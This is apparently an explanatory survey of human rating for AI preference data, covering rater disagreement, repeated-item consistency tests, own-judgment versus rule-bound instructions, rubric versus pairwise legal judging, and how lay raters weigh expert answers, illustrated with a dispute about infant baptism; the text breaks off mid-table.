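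Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, expect the mix of agreement and disagreement among raters to depend on the task. Their example is a classifier that separates factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. They expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence calling Indian religions the most peaceful is evaluative. They predict that raters will split along geographic and demographic lines over a remark that pities some men and ends "Bless them!"

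### DICES and PRISM

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the larger set, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. In the smaller set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers recorded the raters' gender, age group and race or ethnicity, but not their religion.

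Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models simulate human answers, reproduces one of the items. After some small talk, the chatbot tells the user they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to, and the rater is asked whether this is unsafe for any reason. A rater might answer "yes" by mistake, because they read the reply as hostile, or because they are consistently strict about chatbots, and one label is not enough to tell which.

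Comparisons between groups also depended on the statistic. Latino raters agreed with one another most as measured by an agreement coefficient, while white raters agreed most as measured by the share who chose the most popular response. The two measures can rank groups differently because a group that calls nearly everything safe will have large majorities but little agreement beyond chance.

PRISM covers more of what a rater might believe. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked with some of 21 AI models. Participants wrote their own prompts for two conversations on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer without being told what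 a good answer was. They used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100.

Participants described their religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted 137 different descriptions into groups. About 51% of participants were non-religious and 32% were Christian. There were 31 Muslims, 12 Buddhists and five Hindus. The researchers generally counted any mention of a religion as membership, so the groups can include people who belong to a religion by culture but don't believe in it. They also counted Catholics and Baptists together as Christians, so the dispute about the boyfriend's baptism would not show up in the grouped figures.

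In PRISM, model rankings varied with where participants were born. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants born in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those born in Asia. Some of this variation may be chance. Random samples of 100 participants were enough to change the order of the top ten models, and PRISM had only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia.

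Kirk and colleagues found that people rated answers differently even when the dialogue was the same. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants happened to ask some version of "Does God exist?", but fourteen people are too few to show whether belief affected the ratings.

### How much a rater's traits explain

The best estimate of how much raters' traits matter comes from a successor to these datasets, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts from more than 62,000 that an AI model had written at graded levels of harm. They recorded ten demographic traits, including how important religion was to the rater, and 21 psychological measures of traits such as values, moral outlook and empathy. They fitted separate statistical models to see what predicted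 the ratings.

| Predictors | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their combinations | 6.9% |

Raters who had encountered more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. How important religion was to a rater did not by itself predict their ratings.

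A share as small as 2.3% can reflect a large gap between groups. Suppose 60% of believers and 40% of non-believers choose Answer A, with equal numbers in each group. The overall split is even, so the variance of this yes-or-no choice is 0.25. Each group's average lies 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Belief therefore explains 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the variation, despite a gap of 20 percentage points.

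In the same example, the group average is a weak guide to any one person's choice. Guessing a rater's choice from their belief would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

At least some of the remaining variation in PluriHarms has causes other than error. Li and colleagues point out that most of it lies between prompts, where no trait of a rater could explain it. If a tenth of all the variation came from stable differences in strictness between people, traits would explain nearly a quarter of that tenth. The rest could reflect upbringing, experience or convictions that no questionnaire covered.

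Modest group differences can also matter when a developer adds up votes. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. Drawing all 100 from white Americans, rather than from a representative sample, made the outcome slightly better for the average American but worse for non-white Americans. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

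### What divides raters

Annotators' traits show who disagrees, but not what they disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of everyday requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had previously published only merged labels. Four annotators had compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five had scored each pair in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divided if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

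The researchers read samples of divided pairs and noted every likely cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause of the division | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
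| Literary taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotator error. The table gives good reason to doubt that errors explain all of it, since length and format are matters of taste. In about a fifth of the divided pairs, the request itself was also ambiguous.

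But the method cannot measure carelessness, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, which don't show whether an annotator was paying attention. If an inattentive annotator picked the longer of two answers, the disagreement would still look like one about length. The researchers also did not ask anyone the same question twice, so an annotator's preference for short answers may have been temporary.

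Their findings on reward models are firmer. A reward model ought to give the two answers in a divided pair similar scores, so that a developer could spot such pairs by their small gaps. The researchers in effect measured the chance that a divided pair gets a smaller gap than an agreed one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Their Bradley–Terry models got 44–49%, whether trained on majority votes or on every annotator's label, and two leading public reward models got 49% and 40%. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did better, at 55–65%, but would still miss many divided pairs.

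In MultiPref, a model judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed about a pair of answers (74%) as when they agreed (73%). When annotators had split over whether the AI should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%.

If the same holds for contested questions as for everyday ones, a reward model could strongly favour one side on a question that divides Catholics from Baptists, and the developer would not be able to tell from its scores that people disagree.

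### Asking the same person twice

The simplest way to separate a rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters is to repeat some questions. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers about religion, then judge them again a month later. They disagree with each other on 34 pairs in the first round, and each changes their own answer on 18 in the second.

Assume first that each rater has a settled preference on every pair but is equally likely to slip on any of them. Let $w$ be the rate at which a rater contradicts their own earlier answer, $D$ the rate at which the two raters disagree, and $s$ the share of pairs on which their settled preferences are opposed. Where they have the same preference, slips alone make them disagree at rate $w$. Where their preferences are opposed, they disagree at rate $1-w$. So

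$$D = (1-s)\,w + s\,(1-w), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \frac{D-w}{1-2w} = \frac{0.34-0.18}{1-0.36} = 0.25$$

The raters are really opposed on 25 pairs, and slips account for the difference from 34.

If instead neither rater ever slips, but 36 pairs are so ambiguous that each rater answers them at random every time, each rater will change their answer on about half of those pairs, or 18, as before. The random answers will also make the raters disagree on about 18 pairs in the first round, so the other 16 disagreements are stable.

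| | Slips on any pair | 36 ambiguous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which they disagree in round one | 34 | 34 |
| Pairs on which each rater changes their answer | 18 | 18 |
| Pairs on which both change their answer | about 3 | about 9 |
| Pairs with stable opposition | 25 | 16 |

The third row helps distinguish slips from ambiguity. Slips can happen on any pair, so both raters rarely change their answers on the same one, whereas ambiguity leads them to change their answers on the same pairs. With only one round of rating, the researcher would know only the figure of 34.

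Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest checking raters' consistency by repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to measure each rater's consistency precisely. If a rater's true consistency is 82%, 20 repeats could easily give an estimate anywhere from 65% to 99%.

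A rater can be consistent and still be wrong or misunderstand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test. So will a lay annotator who is sure that every church treats baptism as a symbol. The test cannot distinguish that annotator from a Baptist with a considered objection to infant baptism. Only an outside standard, such as a catechism, can separate consistent error from considered disagreement.

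### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every label records a preference. They draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse thought they had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A lay annotator who has never thought about sacraments might give a non-attitude when comparing two answers about baptism.

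PRISM contains some repeats because a few participants sent the same prompt more than once and got the same answer. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

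These classes are the researchers' interpretation. They considered, among other criteria, whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so greetings were almost bound to count as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved questions of value, and none of those four counted as a non-attitude. PRISM participants also saw several answers at once, so a greeting's score may have depended on the answers shown with it.

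The paper gives conflicting figures for how common such inconsistency is. For nearly identical items in PRISM, the main text reports score gaps of at least 15 points in 20% of pairs, but an appendix reports 55% using the same cutoffs for similarity and score.

### Does filtering remove noise or dissent?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful.

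PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the filter had to measure something else. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, using only the themes on which three AI models agreed. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}$$

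A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole set. The researchers averaged each rater's ratios and split the raters at the median. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, counting any rating above 50 as "harmful".

The headline figure is hard to match to the counts in the appendix. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Verdicts also change easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts.

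The ratio can also penalise careful judgment, which is a bigger problem. Two raters might score five requests about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a demand for instructions. One reacts mainly to the topic and gives 85, 90, 80, 90 and 85. The other follows the danger of each request and gives 10, 30, 60, 85 and 95. The variances are 14 and 1,034. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of about 1,000, the first rater gets a ratio of 0.01 and the second a ratio of 1.03. The filter would favour the first, even if the second would give exactly the same scores a month later. PluriHarms makes this likely because its prompts deliberately range from benign to harmful.

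The less consistent half also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, and they warn that ordinary averaging gives unstable, permissive judgments the same weight as stable ones. But the gap could have several causes. A rater who moves the slider at random will average about 50, which looks permissive on a prompt that others rate at 80. A rater who thinks most questions about dangerous subjects are harmless will also look permissive, and excluding that person would remove a dissenting view from the data.

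Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably did not single out one social group, though it could still have removed more people with a particular opinion. Inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the rater. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio that traits left unexplained, while differences between raters account for only about a ninth. Because inconsistency depends so much on the topic, excluding raters entirely is an imprecise way to deal with it.

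A better test used prompts that meant the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Even in this test, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters as a whole scored the reworded reactor request 15 points lower. Some may have seen a real difference between the two requests, since one involved ignoring alarms and the other maximising power.

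To find out whether a filter removes noise or dissent, researchers would have to show the same prompts again to the people it excludes. The filter removed a minority view if they give the same low scores as before, and noise if their scores vary widely.

### Few questions about doctrine or law

None of these datasets reliably separates error, ambiguity and stable difference, even for safety and everyday requests, and they provide less evidence about doctrine and law. The smaller DICES set mainly covered race, politics, gender, misinformation and medicine. PluriHarms annotators judged whether prompts were harmful, not whether answers were correct. PRISM has a cluster of conversations on religion and spirituality, but participants chose their own prompts, so few people judged the same answer.

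The datasets also don't record what raters knew about the subject. PRISM includes religion and education, but a Christian with a degree may know less about Catholic sacraments than an atheist who has studied them. A dataset on doctrine would need to record each rater's denomination, test their knowledge of the teaching in question, and show them some items twice. If a rater twice chose the answer that misstated Catholic teaching, the knowledge test would help to show whether they consistently misunderstood the teaching or understood it and preferred that answer anyway.

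## Experiments that change the instructions or the form of the question

PKU-SafeRLHF gave its annotators more detailed instructions than HH-RLHF did, but its prompts, answers and annotators were also different. To isolate the effect of instructions, a researcher has to give several groups of annotators the same items and change only the question they are asked.

### Own judgment or a rulebook

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" It had own-judgment instructions, under which raters give their personal view with few rules. The second group had rule-bound instructions, under which raters apply a detailed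 written standard whatever their own view. It decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and had long guidelines to consult. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

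Fleiss' kappa is an agreement coefficient for more than two raters. The first group's 73.9% agreement is only about seven points above the 67% or so that its kappa implies would occur by chance. Chance agreement is that high when roughly four in five labels are the same.

The third group shows that telling raters a standard exists is not enough. Its raters disagreed with one another about much the same posts as the own-judgment group did, so Röttger and colleagues infer that they fell back on their own views. Likewise, a developer who asks lay annotators to prefer the answer "more faithful to Catholic teaching", with a sentence of explanation, may get each rater's own idea of Catholic teaching.

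The jump to 0.78 is easy to misread because guidelines can raise agreement by replacing the raters' views with the writer's. Suppose a priest writes guidelines that always favor the answer treating the boyfriend's infant baptism as real, and a Baptist minister writes guidelines that always favor the other answer. Each rater follows the guidelines they receive 97% of the time. Two raters with the same guidelines will agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or 94%, of pairs, which is about the figure in the experiment. Two raters with different guidelines will agree on 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 6%. Each dataset would look excellent by its own agreement figures, but the raters' beliefs about baptism would have almost no influence on either one.

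Röttger and colleagues recommend rule-bound instructions to developers who want a model to apply one chosen belief consistently. They add that written guidelines at least make the chosen belief visible, so outsiders can challenge it. Disagreement between annotators also becomes useful, because it means either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap.

For doctrinal questions, the instructions are often meant to replace the raters' own views. But somebody has to turn the catechism into instructions, and Röttger and colleagues point out that writing guidelines takes knowledge of the topic, so a specialist is needed to write the instructions instead of to rate the answers. Writing them can also be a large job. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

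### Factual labels and rule-violation labels

If a rule is detailed, raters could report only whether the facts it names are present, and a computer could then apply the rule. Rubrics work this way when a judge ticks criteria and a formula adds up the points. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as asking people directly whether something breaks the rule.

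Researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 workers from Mechanical Turk judged every item in each of two conditions.

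In the first condition, workers said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any of them. In the second, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues call the first kind of label "descriptive", a word Röttger and colleagues use for own-judgment labels. "Factual labels" and "rule-violation labels" are clearer names for the two kinds. In Balagopalan and colleagues' scheme, even the labels Röttger's annotators gave under detailed rules count as factual, because those annotators reported whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's policy.

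Logically, the two conditions should give the same result, but factual labels produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. That share rose to 63% among contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the majority.

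Workers in the second condition knew what the judgment was for, and this might have changed their idea of "high skin exposure". The researchers therefore ran a third condition in which workers reported features after learning the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap remained, and for comments the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Neither the wording of the question (compliance or violation) nor the order in which workers gave the verdict and the reasons made a significant difference.

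Some of the gap may come from mistakes adding up across features. A worker who ticks each absent feature by mistake 10% of the time will tick at least one of three in 27% of harmless items (1 − 0.9³), whereas the direct question allows only one chance for error. This cannot easily explain why workers reported 11 of the 12 features more often in the first condition, since each of those comparisons involves a single feature. But the comparison is imperfect, because workers in the second condition ticked features as reasons for a verdict.

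Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh mistakes differently when they are judging somebody. A wrong description of a dog harms nobody, but a wrong finding against its owner might. Suppose a rater believes with probability $p$ that the dog is too large. Let $C_w$ be the cost of wrongly finding a violation and $C_m$ the cost of missing one. The rater should find a violation when the expected cost of letting the dog pass is greater:

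$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_w, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

The threshold for voting that there is a violation is 50% certainty if a wrongful finding and a missed violation are equally bad, and 67% if a wrongful finding is twice as bad. If 12 of 20 raters are more than 50% sure that the dog is too large, but only seven are more than 67% sure, then 60% will vote for a violation in the first condition and 35% in the second, even though their beliefs are the same in both.

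The gap also appeared in trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against rule-violation labels. Those trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. On the forum comments, changing to rule-violation labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1%. However, which of these two models did better varied from one random start to another.

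A developer can ask lay annotators for a factual label ("Does this answer misstate Catholic teaching?") or a rule-violation label ("Does this answer break our rule against misstating a church's teaching?"). Annotators would probably be more lenient on the second question. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the rule-violation label as the right target where a system is meant to reproduce human verdicts. That is reasonable for a rule against disrespect to believers, where the verdict depends partly on how much to forgive. It is less reasonable for doctrine, because a false statement about the sacraments remains false however reluctant the rater is to penalise it. A developer who wants to know how often a model errs should therefore ask the factual question and decide on penalties separately.

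### Rubric scores or pairwise choices

The answer format can matter as much as the wording. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work both by scoring it against rubrics and by choosing between two pieces. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test that the legal AI company Harvey designed to represent the work of large law firms. They included making a chart for a board of directors that compares three ways to finance the company, and helping a party object to a subpoena. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for good features and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

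There is no independent measure of which of two legal memos is better, so the researchers set the quality ranking in advance by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level. The lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, alternated between rubric and comparison tasks. On a rubric task, a lawyer scored one answer from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs and could not call a tie. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

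| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the planted order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons that followed the planted order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which for three levels reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum d^2$$

where $d$ is the difference between a level's planted rank and the rank it received. The right order scores 1, an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random orders average 0. The lawyers' pooled choices therefore put the three levels in the right order on most tasks, while the pooled rubric scores did little better than chance.

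The correlation describes the lawyers as a group rather than individually. About 17 of them compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently picks the planted winner 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that adding lawyers would not help the rubric scores in the same way, because the average would converge on whatever the rubric rewards, which may not be the planted order.

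The experiment thus shows which format better recovers an order created by prompting. It may not show which format better detects good legal work, because the prompting mainly changed the length of the answers. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A lay annotator who always picked the longer answer would have matched the prompted order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

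The researchers followed this up by reversing the lengths. For 300 pairs that lawyers had already judged, they kept the excellent answer and generated a new lower-level one that was longer. Twelve of the original lawyers judged these pairs. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, and now preferred it 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model in which $L$ is the part of the preference associated with length and $Q$ is the rest:

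$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L$ = 0.133 and $Q$ = 0.070. On these assumptions, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent answers, though the remaining share could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. This does not show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the new answers may have improved in substance as they got longer.

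The most experienced lawyers followed the planted order least. Those with 20 or more years of practice picked the higher-level answer in 56% of comparisons, against 75% for those with three years or fewer, although the less experienced group had only three lawyers. Perhaps senior lawyers give less credit for length or read less carefully. If the planted order were a good measure of legal quality, experience would probably not make lawyers worse at recognizing it.

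The rubrics may also have scored low because they measured whether the necessary points were present, which the prompting changed less than the depth and length of the discussion. When the researchers compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In one task, the question is which form a company must file when shareholders contest its proposal, and the rubric has only two criteria. If an intermediate answer names the correct form, the lawyer is right to give it the same credit as an excellent one. Removing deductions barely improved the match between the human scores and the planted order, so deductions were not the main problem.

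Model judges also followed the planted order more often in pairwise choices than in rubric comparisons. This was true of all eight models in the study. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, followed it in 89% of pairwise choices and 47% of rubric comparisons. Quality and length were associated in the answers that both the models and the lawyers saw, so the agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that either was judging substance.

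Yang and colleagues do not recommend abandoning rubrics, because a rubric can show why one answer scored higher. This matters especially for doctrine, which a rubric lets annotators score separately from warmth and length.

### Smaller units and forced rankings

Taking the items to be judged from the answer itself is more flexible than using a rubric of features that its writer foresaw. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) interviewed four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work and found that the lawyers mentally split an answer into separate assertions. The researchers had an AI model split the answers this way. A reviewer then tags each assertion as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing.

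Their example is a question about payment terms in a contract. The answer contains two correct and relevant points and one irrelevant one, and omits that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. Correctness is the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and incorrect points, or 2/2 = 1. Relevance combines the share of accurate points that are relevant (2/3) and the share of needed points that the answer includes (also 2/3). The relevance score is therefore 0.67, and a single overall rating would not separate it from correctness.

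Two legal experts evaluated answers to 150 questions about contracts, first on a five-point scale and then point by point, to test whether splitting up an answer helps people agree. Their agreement rose from 77% to 88% on correctness, but only from 53% to 54% on relevance.

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, which may be high for correctness because most answers were fully correct. If each reviewer independently marked 90% of answers as fully correct, they would agree on at least 81%. Two people also have more ways to differ over a flawless answer on a five-point scale than with a set of tags. Even so, the contrast between correctness and relevance is plausible. Reviewers can check whether a point is correct against the contract, but they have to decide for themselves what the questioner needs, even when they judge smaller units.

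The same would probably happen with Answer B about the boyfriend's baptism. Two reviewers with a catechism could agree to tag "all Christians agree that baptism is a symbol" as incorrect. Isolating "neither of them is wrong" would not help them, because how a reviewer tags it depends on whether they accept infant baptism.

The form of the question can even reverse which system comes out best. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems for answering questions about Vietnamese statutes. Two graduate students with Vietnamese legal training judged the answers to 27 questions. They rated each answer on three criteria from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and separately ranked the four systems from first to last.

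| System | Completeness | Factual grounding | Legal correctness | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese throughout | 2.89 | 2.52 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| English question, translated before the search | 2.94 | 2.57 | 3.06 | 2.43 |
| English question, Vietnamese statutes | 2.72 | 2.48 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| English question, translated statutes | 2.80 | 2.69 | 3.07 | 2.33 |

The third system was rated best on every criterion but had the worst average rank. The fourth was rated worst for grounding and legal correctness but ranked first overall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ratings on criteria diverged from overall preference, but say that their design cannot show which features of the answers caused this.

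This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 27 questions and two annotators, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.34 between the best and worst average ranks. The ratings for both grounding and legal correctness also put the four systems in exactly the reverse of their order in the ranking, as would happen if the annotators had read a scale upside down. The students' grounding ratings had a rank correlation of −0.35 with an automatic check of whether the statutes supported each claim. A misread scale would explain that too, though the divergence could be real.

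### Ambiguity in the rules themselves

Annotators agreed almost unanimously when they followed Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines, but developers often work with one-sentence principles. To measure how much room for interpretation such principles leave, He and colleagues took 56 rules from Claude's constitution and reworded each as a requirement for an answer. Five open-weight models then judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

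For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This much disagreement is easy to reach, because five judges who each stray at random in only 13% of cases will fail to be unanimous about half the time. The worst rules included a requirement to recognise universal equality and fair treatment, and another to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". On both, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations. Judges straying at random would have to do so in nearly a third of cases to disagree that often.

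The models also differed in how broadly they read a rule. He and colleagues asked each one to judge under a narrow reading, close to the text, and under a broad reading, based on the rule's purpose. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the model's verdict without guidance. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, but most gave a narrow reading to the rule against being harmful or offensive to non-Western cultural traditions. For example, an answer that accurately reports a Hindu reformer's criticism of caste would comply under a narrow reading because it insults nobody, but it might break the rule under a broad reading because some believers could take offence.

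Telling the judges how to read a rule usually reduced their disagreement. The researchers tried 12 interpretive instructions, adapted from the conventions courts use to interpret statutes, on the five most divisive rules and 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 bits when they split four to one and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. For every rule, average entropy was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no interpretive instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about benefiting humanity.

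But a panel told to read narrowly will clear the answer about caste more uniformly, and one told to read broadly may condemn it just as uniformly. The other method from He and colleagues, which rewrites a rule until simulated interpreters agree on it, also aims at consistency. All their judges were models, so the figures do not show how much human raters would disagree about the same sentences.

He and colleagues note that legislators sometimes leave wording ambiguous on purpose, so that people with different aims can vote for the same text. A priest and a Baptist minister might both approve a rule that answers must "respect what baptism means", each with his own church's meaning in mind. They would disagree again as soon as a rater had to apply the rule to the boyfriend.

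OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec has combined broad aims with detailed guidance. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it highlighted default guidance on formatting and delivery, including bullet points and code snippets. That version also made a warm, empathetic and helpful style the default, and explained how a model should balance a user's autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm.

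OpenAI wrote the Model Spec for models and may give raters more specific instructions. But a rater who has only broad aims must decide whether warmth or accuracy comes first when a kind answer about baptism blurs the doctrine. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, annotators who were given a standard with little detail agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinion.

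## Lay people and specialists judging the same material

A developer can tell raters to put accuracy before warmth, but the raters still have to recognise which answer is accurate. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two experts to trust when they disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them. A lay annotator comparing two answers about baptism is in much the same position.

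### How a novice can choose between experts

An expert argues largely from statements that a novice cannot check, which Goldman calls esoteric. The novice therefore has to judge the expert instead of the argument, and Goldman lists five signs that might help.

| Sign | What the novice looks for | What a rater comparing two unsigned answers has |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert rebuts the other's points and the other has no reply | Two separate texts that do not reply to each other |
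| Agreement | Other experts take the same side | Nothing, unless the rater looks it up |
| Credentials | Degrees, accreditation or other experts' assessments | Nothing, since a model wrote both answers |
| Interests | One expert has a reason to lie or a likely bias | Nothing that separates the two answers |
| Track record | The expert's earlier claims turned out to be true | Nothing |

Goldman is cautious about even the first sign. An expert who answers all of a rival's points, while the rival answers none, probably knows more. Quick and smooth delivery is much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A rater who reads two answers side by side sees no rebuttals, and so is left mostly with the weaker evidence of smoothness.

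Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge now may become checkable by anyone later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Legal claims can sometimes be checked this way too, such as a lawyer's prediction of how a court will rule. But no comparable event will show a lay person whether an infant baptism was real.

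In *No Trespassing!*, Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's signs are good and that people use them, but denies that a novice can apply them well enough to settle a dispute. To judge how much weight to give agreement among many scientists, for example, a novice must know whether they reached their views independently. Scientists properly rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Levy concludes that people mostly use the signs to extend the trust they already have to new sources. If so, a Baptist rater will tend to trust an answer that sounds like their minister, and a Catholic rater one that sounds like a priest, and each will choose well only if that original trust was well placed.

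### Legal advice with the source hidden and shown

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how lay people react to expert writing when they don't know who wrote it. They ran three experiments with 288 people in Britain, using 18 questions modelled on posts to an online legal advice forum, six each on traffic, planning and property law. Three lawyers, one for each field, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered every question in about a paragraph. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by lawyers and nine by the model, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

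| Experiment | Participants | Source of the advice | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
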